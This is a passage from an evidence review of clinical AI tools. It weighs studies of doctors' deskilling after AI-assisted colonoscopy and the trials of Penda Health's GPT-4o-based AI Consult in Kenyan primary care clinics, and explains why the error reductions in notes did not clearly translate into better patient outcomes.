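Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when the software was on. Unlike automation bias, this reliance would affect doctors when the software is off.

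On 1 January 2022, soon after the centres introduced the AI tool, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. That is possible, but the count excludes the screening colonoscopies that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

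A change in the patients seems a more serious possibility, since people from further down a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients, which limits how well any adjustment can correct for differences between the groups.

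The results with the tool on add to this doubt because they were also below the earlier rate, at 25.3% against 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. A group of patients with fewer adenomas would lower both later rates. Loss of skill could also lower both, but only if the software caught just some of the adenomas that the doctors had started to miss.

Much of the fall came from one centre, where detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. At the other three combined, detection fell by about 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so there was no sign that doctors had begun to miss the more dangerous growths.

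Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A reminder can restore a habit such as scanning the edges of the screen, but a doctor who no longer recognises a flat adenoma needs retraining.

The Hospitalist quoted the Polish team as saying that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In a later reply, printed alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the team called for better trials and described its study as hypothesis-generating, which fits the evidence better.

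### Follow-ups from Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
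| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the start and the end. For the experienced doctors, who are the closest match to those in Poland, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. This is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but it does not rule out a smaller loss. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

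Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm. The Polish doctors' detection rate for advanced adenomas did not change, so they may mainly have stopped noticing tiny ones. If so, the same change in Norway would hardly have affected the results.

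A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without the software did not decline while doctors continued to use it for other patients. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Henry and East noticed that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without the software and 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggest that the boxes the software draws on the screen may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* points out that there were only 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it, with an average size of about 2 cm. It is hard to believe that the boxes made doctors overlook so many growths of that size, so the team's own explanation, that the two groups of patients differed, is more likely.

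News coverage has been less cautious. A month after the Norwegian results came out, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported evidence that people in medicine and other fields were starting to lose skills, and its headline called the early results "not good". For colonoscopy, one study found a loss of skill that other changes could explain and two found none, so a loss is possible but not established.

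### Measuring a change in the operator

Even if unproven, an effect of this kind shows a gap in the other evidence, because a developer cannot document it in advance and a short trial usually ends before it could develop.

A longer trial could make a loss of skill look like a benefit of the tool if the same doctors work both with and without it. In the Polish data, after the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, an apparent gain of 2.9 points. But that 25.3% was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before the tool arrived. Any loss of skill would have lowered the rate without the tool and so made the tool look more effective. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this effect inflated the gains in some earlier randomised trials.

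The Veterans study avoided the problem by comparing facilities that had the tool with facilities that didn't. But it did not test doctors at the equipped facilities with the tool off, so it could measure the benefit of having the tool but not any loss of unaided skill. A study could measure both by giving the tool to randomly chosen hospitals and then switching it off on random days. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the tool for all its facilities, which will remove the comparison group, though it could still switch the tool off on random days.

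Whether a loss of skill would matter depends on how often doctors have to work without the tool. Van de Sande and colleagues draw a comparison with calculators and autopilot, and see no harm in doctors practising a task less if software does it reliably, as long as they can still manage when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Doctors would need their unaided skill at short notice if a cyberattack hit their hospital, and they would also need it if they moved to a clinic that cannot afford the software.

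Trainees who use AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. An editorial on the Veterans study, quoted by Calafiore, warns that the tool could become a crutch that hides a lack of skill until it is taken away. The Norwegian results offer only limited reassurance about trainees, because every doctor in the study had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Junior security analysts who have always had a language model explain commands may likewise never learn to read them. eSentire's logs could show that analysts kept asking for explanations, but not whether they could still read a command by themselves.

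## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: from error review to randomised trial

AI Consult gives clinicians feedback on whatever brings a patient to a primary care clinic, from a baby's cold to an adult's chest pain. It runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often treat patients without a doctor to consult. Researchers have since tested it in safety reviews, a comparison of error rates and a randomised trial. Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and doctors who read the notes found fewer errors in them, but the trial did not establish that patients fared better.

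### Tests on written cases

Doctors with a good AI adviser do not always do better than doctors without one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 marked both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

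The 92% comes from only three runs through the same six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. Even so, the doctors seem to have missed much of what the model could offer. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study did not test these explanations.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 doctors to decide what to do next in five cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. The graders gave points for every reasonable answer and took none away for wrong ones, so some doctors may have scored higher simply by writing more.

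*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used cases much closer to Penda's work. Kenyan nurses wrote the cases, and 51 doctors, more than half of them in their first year of practice, answered by hand. Six experienced family doctors then rated the doctors' answers to 507 cases, and those of five language models, on a five-point scale. For following guidelines, the doctors' answers averaged 2.86 and the models' 4.25 to 4.72. The gap was widest for avoiding omissions of critical information, where the doctors' answers scored 2.58 and the best model's 4.68.

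However, the doctors and the models had different tasks. The doctors wrote as if advising a nurse, who would already know the basics, while the models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Longer answers omit less, and the graders may also have been able to tell from the length who wrote an answer. Length is a weaker explanation for why the models' advice also seemed less likely to cause harm, so the models probably did have more relevant knowledge. But Mwaniki and colleagues warn against treating the scores as proof of better clinical performance.

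This benchmark could not have guided Penda's decision to use AI Consult, because the researchers collected the models' answers in July and August 2025, after the trial had finished enrolling patients. They also did not test GPT-4o. In a similar Rwandan test, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, GPT-4o averaged 4.48 out of 5. Results on written cases also depend on the task. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports on a test of 21 models, which were weak at listing the possible causes of a patient's symptoms.

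### Version 1 and two safety reviews

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. An officer had to press a button to get advice, which often ran to several paragraphs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team checked the advice in 100 cases and found none of it unsafe.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which a panel of Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 visits from mid-2024. They judged that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases but included something potentially harmful in 115, or 7.8%. At that rate, Penda's audit would have had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding no harmful advice, so the two sets of reviewers must have used different standards or seen rather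 different advice.

The panel found the harmful recommendations reflected in the officer's final notes in 58% of cases, while officers reduced only 22% of the risks that were already in their notes before they asked for advice. This gap may partly reflect officers leaving their notes unchanged, rather than preferring bad advice to good. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a mistake that the officer had already written down. An officer can "follow" such advice by changing nothing, and officers changed nothing in 62% of all visits. Follow-up found no patient whom the advice had harmed.

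### How version 2 reads a visit

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a check that runs by itself:

1. The officer fills in one part of the record, such as the symptoms, test orders, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to the next.
2. The record system sends GPT-4o everything the officer has entered so far, without the patient's name. It adds instructions on Kenyan diseases and guidelines, with examples of problems that deserve each level of warning.
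3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and needs no action. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
5. The officer decides what to do. If the record changes, GPT-4o checks it again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked a blood test that showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged this, and the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. The tool depends entirely on what the officer types, so it cannot comment on a rash that the officer did not notice or record.

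Penda had to work out when AI Consult should interrupt officers. In early tests the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early design, closing a red pop-up triggered a new check and sometimes another pop-up, which could trap officers in a loop. Penda also stopped giving red warnings for many gaps in the patient's history, because officers would have had to write far more than they normally did to fill them all. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or blood pressure, still triggered a red warning.

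### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the new version at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the officers at each clinic access to it. After some officers left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. It ran silently for the second group, so Penda could count the warnings those officers would have received. The study's headline figure is 39,849 visits, but the group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579, probably because somebody swapped two digits.

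OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to look for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors did not know that the study concerned an AI tool. They saw only the written record and scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as an error. The table covers the main period, from March onwards. Its error rates are approximate, calculated from the reductions and the "number needed to treat" that Korom and colleagues report.

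| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one, so this does little to weaken the evidence for the reductions.

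The reliance on written records is a more serious weakness. AI Consult prompts officers for missing details, and by the end of the study those with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. A doctor reading the record cannot tell whether the officer failed to ask a question or just didn't write down the answer. This matters most in history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest. Better note-taking probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, because the doctors also found fewer wrong medicines with the tool, and prescriptions are closer to what the patient received.

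Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the records, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (22% and 19%) than the doctors' ratings did. Korom and colleagues caution that officers who had learned to write notes acceptable to one language model may have produced notes that other language models rated more favourably.

The tool's colours were informative, but it also missed many treatment errors, if the doctors' ratings are right. The doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last warning about treatment was still red, and in 34% of those where it was green.

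Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients by telephone. Patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had not (12.3%). Perhaps they were pleased to get the medicine they wanted. If so, a tool that stops unnecessary antibiotics could make patients less satisfied and more likely to seek further treatment, even though it improved their care.

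Two patient deaths reported to Penda during the study show how the tool might help and how it can fail. A young adult with chest pain saw an officer who did not have the tool, while AI Consult, running in silent mode, produced several red warnings. An infant with low oxygen saw an officer whose tool recommended oxygen. But this was early in the study, when red warnings did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

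### The effort behind the 2025 results

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red warning unresolved. In February this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so officers who could see the warnings were doing little more about them than officers who could not. Penda then appointed an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to coach the others, discussed successful cases in training sessions and told each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

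The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, but Penda also made the tool faster and rewrote its instructions during that month, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

The officers without the tool did not get the coaching either. Regular feedback from a respected colleague might reduce errors even without software, so the 13% and 16% reductions apply to the tool and the coaching together. The model also set the measure that Penda coached officers to improve. An officer can clear a red warning by examining the patient again or by adding a sentence to the notes.

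Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red warning also fell over the weeks, from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed in the other group. This suggests learning rather than the loss of skill that researchers fear from AI use in colonoscopy, although officers may partly have learned to write notes that avoid warnings.

OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and the authors worked for OpenAI, Penda or Nairobi County. These ties were a good reason to run a trial with a different funder and an outcome that did not depend on the notes.

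### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended and enrolled patients at all 16 clinics until mid-July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it, and PATH, a non-profit health organisation, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda free computing and technical advice but had no role in the trial's analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

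A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to have AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from a warning would still know it when seeing the next patient. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who telephoned them after 3 and 14 days knew which group the patient's officer was in.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It covered a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or more specialised care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family doctors independently judged each reported event without knowing the officer's group. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making*, a description written before the results, gives fewer return visits and emergencies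 as the aim, so the researchers did not pick the outcome after seeing the data.

The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients. It excluded patients the assistants could not reach and those who had seen more than one officer.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

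After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, this means the risk was about 23% lower with the tool, although the unadjusted percentage of treatment failures was slightly higher.

### Why the two results point in opposite directions

The most likely reason is that the two groups had different mixes of clinics. In 2025 Penda had split the officers within each clinic, but the trial report describes no such split. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult but 9% of those without it, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because their patients are sicker or find it easier to come back, the raw totals make the group with more patients from those clinics look worse than it should.

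A tool can then reduce failures at every clinic and still seem to increase them overall, just as an alert in a trial like SCREEN can save lives in every period and look harmful in the combined totals. The adjusted analysis avoids this by, in effect, comparing officers at the same clinic, and it gives less influence to any single officer with an unusual number of failures. Agweyu and colleagues do not give the failure rate for each clinic, so readers cannot check how much of the reversal comes from differences between clinics and how much from such officers.

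The adjusted result is the better one to use, but it depends on the statistical model being right. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. However, the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall result because single clinics had so few failures, so this agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

News reports have not always distinguished the raw result from the adjusted one. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", adding that it was not statistically significant. That decrease appears only after adjustment. In the raw counts, the group with the tool had eight more failures.

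### What the interval rules out

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The interval makes it unlikely that the tool had an effect that large or raised the odds of failure by more than 8%. It is compatible with a 40% reduction, no effect or a slight increase.

The researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, and conclude that any benefit is "probably modest". That is true in absolute terms, because failures were already rare. But Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if all of them resembled those in the trial, five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer a year. Using GPT-4o costs 4 cents per patient, which most clinics would gladly pay for a reduction of that size.

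The trial had too few patients to detect a benefit of that size reliably. Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. The researchers would have needed about 32,000 patients, more than three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, using the trial's own allowance for patients who share an officer. They estimated that studying deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

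Small numbers also limit what the trial can show about safety. The independent reviewers did not attribute any death or hospital admission to AI Consult, but the interval for these events runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. Research assistants lost touch with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other, about 1% of all patients. A few undiscovered failures among them could shift a result based on only 196 failures.

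### Notes, treatment plans and red warnings

The clearest gains were in the records. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and rated those with AI Consult higher. The odds of a higher rating were 74% greater for the diagnosis, 71% greater for the treatment plan and 68% greater for the completeness of the notes. All three differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* put this result in its headline and mentioned the patient outcome below it.

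The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424, or 92% in total. They considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These ratings are reassuring about the warnings that appeared, but they do not cover problems that AI Consult missed.

Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of the 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's response to the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. Since they approved of most of the advice, they presumably wanted officers to follow more of it. Officers may have had reasons that the record did not show, such as a patient who could not afford another test.

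For a time, a configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. This affected 45 visits, about 1% of the control group's total, too few to hide a real effect.

Earlier exposure to the tool could matter more. The trial began just after the 2025 study, at almost the same clinics, so some officers in its control group had presumably spent ten weeks using the tool and being coached on it. If they kept what they had learned, they would have performed better than officers who had never used the tool, and the trial would understate the tool's effect in clinics new to it.

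### Better records without better results

The simplest explanation is that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. Agweyu and colleagues found little sign of improvement in specific decisions. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of the patients with fever in this analysis when they had the tool and 79% when they did not. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it, and there was no clear difference in the treatment of malaria or malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so moderate improvements could have gone undetected. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, which suggests some change in prescribing, but the researchers had not planned that analysis beforehand.

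Care may also have improved in ways that rarely affect patients within 14 days. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the officer does. Doctors in the 2025 study judged that about half of all visits had treatment errors, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most such errors therefore cannot have had serious consequences within two weeks.

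Suppose a treatment error doubles a patient's risk of failure, and AI Consult reduces errors from 57% of visits to 49%, as in 2025. By a rough calculation, the failure rate would then fall only from 2.0% to 1.9%, and a trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. Even if AI Consult did improve treatment, the trial would probably find no difference in failure rates.

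A longer follow-up would catch some benefits that the trial missed. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow warning about his heart rate led the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home, he might well have seemed fine on day 14. But one case cannot show how often this happens. Some long-term benefit should come from diagnosing conditions such as high blood pressure, but the trial found no increase in new diagnoses.

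Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's standards were already high, which left less to improve. Penda audits its officers regularly, and an earlier system of built-in reminders had raised their compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. This is a good reason to expect different results in a rural public clinic, but they may not be better, because such a clinic may lack the tests and medicines that the tool recommends. High standards are a less convincing explanation for the result at Penda itself, given how many errors the doctors found there in 2025.

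The studies also differed in coaching. The trial added no incentives for officers to use AI Consult, whereas Penda had pushed hard for its use in the main part of the 2025 study. During that period, officers with the tool spent about three minutes longer on each patient than their colleagues did. In the trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. The two studies may not have measured time in the same way, but the figures are consistent with officers paying less attention to the warnings in the trial.

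The small number of failures is certainly part of the explanation, but it is not evidence that the tool works. A larger trial could just as well find an odds ratio of 1. Records improved but decisions about specific conditions barely changed, so a small benefit for patients seems more likely than a large one. Researchers could record a sample of consultations and compare them with the officers' notes to find out whether care had improved or only the notes had.

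### A trial of an old model

By the time the trial appeared in June 2026, GPT-4o was well behind newer models. Korom and colleagues had already named better ones in 2025, and OpenAI reported that o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on the company's own health benchmark. A sceptic could say that the trial tested a product nobody should still be buying.

A newer model would probably notice more of the errors that GPT-4o marked green, and a more persuasive explanation might convince more clinical officers to act. The GPT-4o results don't rule out a larger benefit from newer models, but they also don't show that those models are safe, since a new model may make different mistakes.

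But a better model would not remove the other obstacles. Reviewers already approved of 92% of the red warnings, yet officers fully followed fewer than one in five. Patients with a cold would still recover without help, and serious failures would still be rare. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". If so, the model's age cannot be the main reason for the trial's result. Speed also matters. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because slower models that reason at length would have given their advice after the officer had moved on.

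The delay was mostly avoidable. Enrolment took only 12 weeks, but the journal received the paper five months after enrolment ended and published it six months later. Penda could keep randomising officers each time it changes the model, using the same telephone calls and definition of failure. Over several rounds, this would provide the larger number of patients that the first trial lacked and show whether newer models do better.

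Any such comparison requires a reliable record of which model gave the advice. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* found that GPT-4's answers to practice questions for the British medical licensing exam improved over 18 months, while the product kept the same name and OpenAI did not disclose its updates. The record for AI Consult is not entirely clear either, because Agweyu and colleagues name the May 2025 release of GPT-4o as its model but enrolled their first patients in April.
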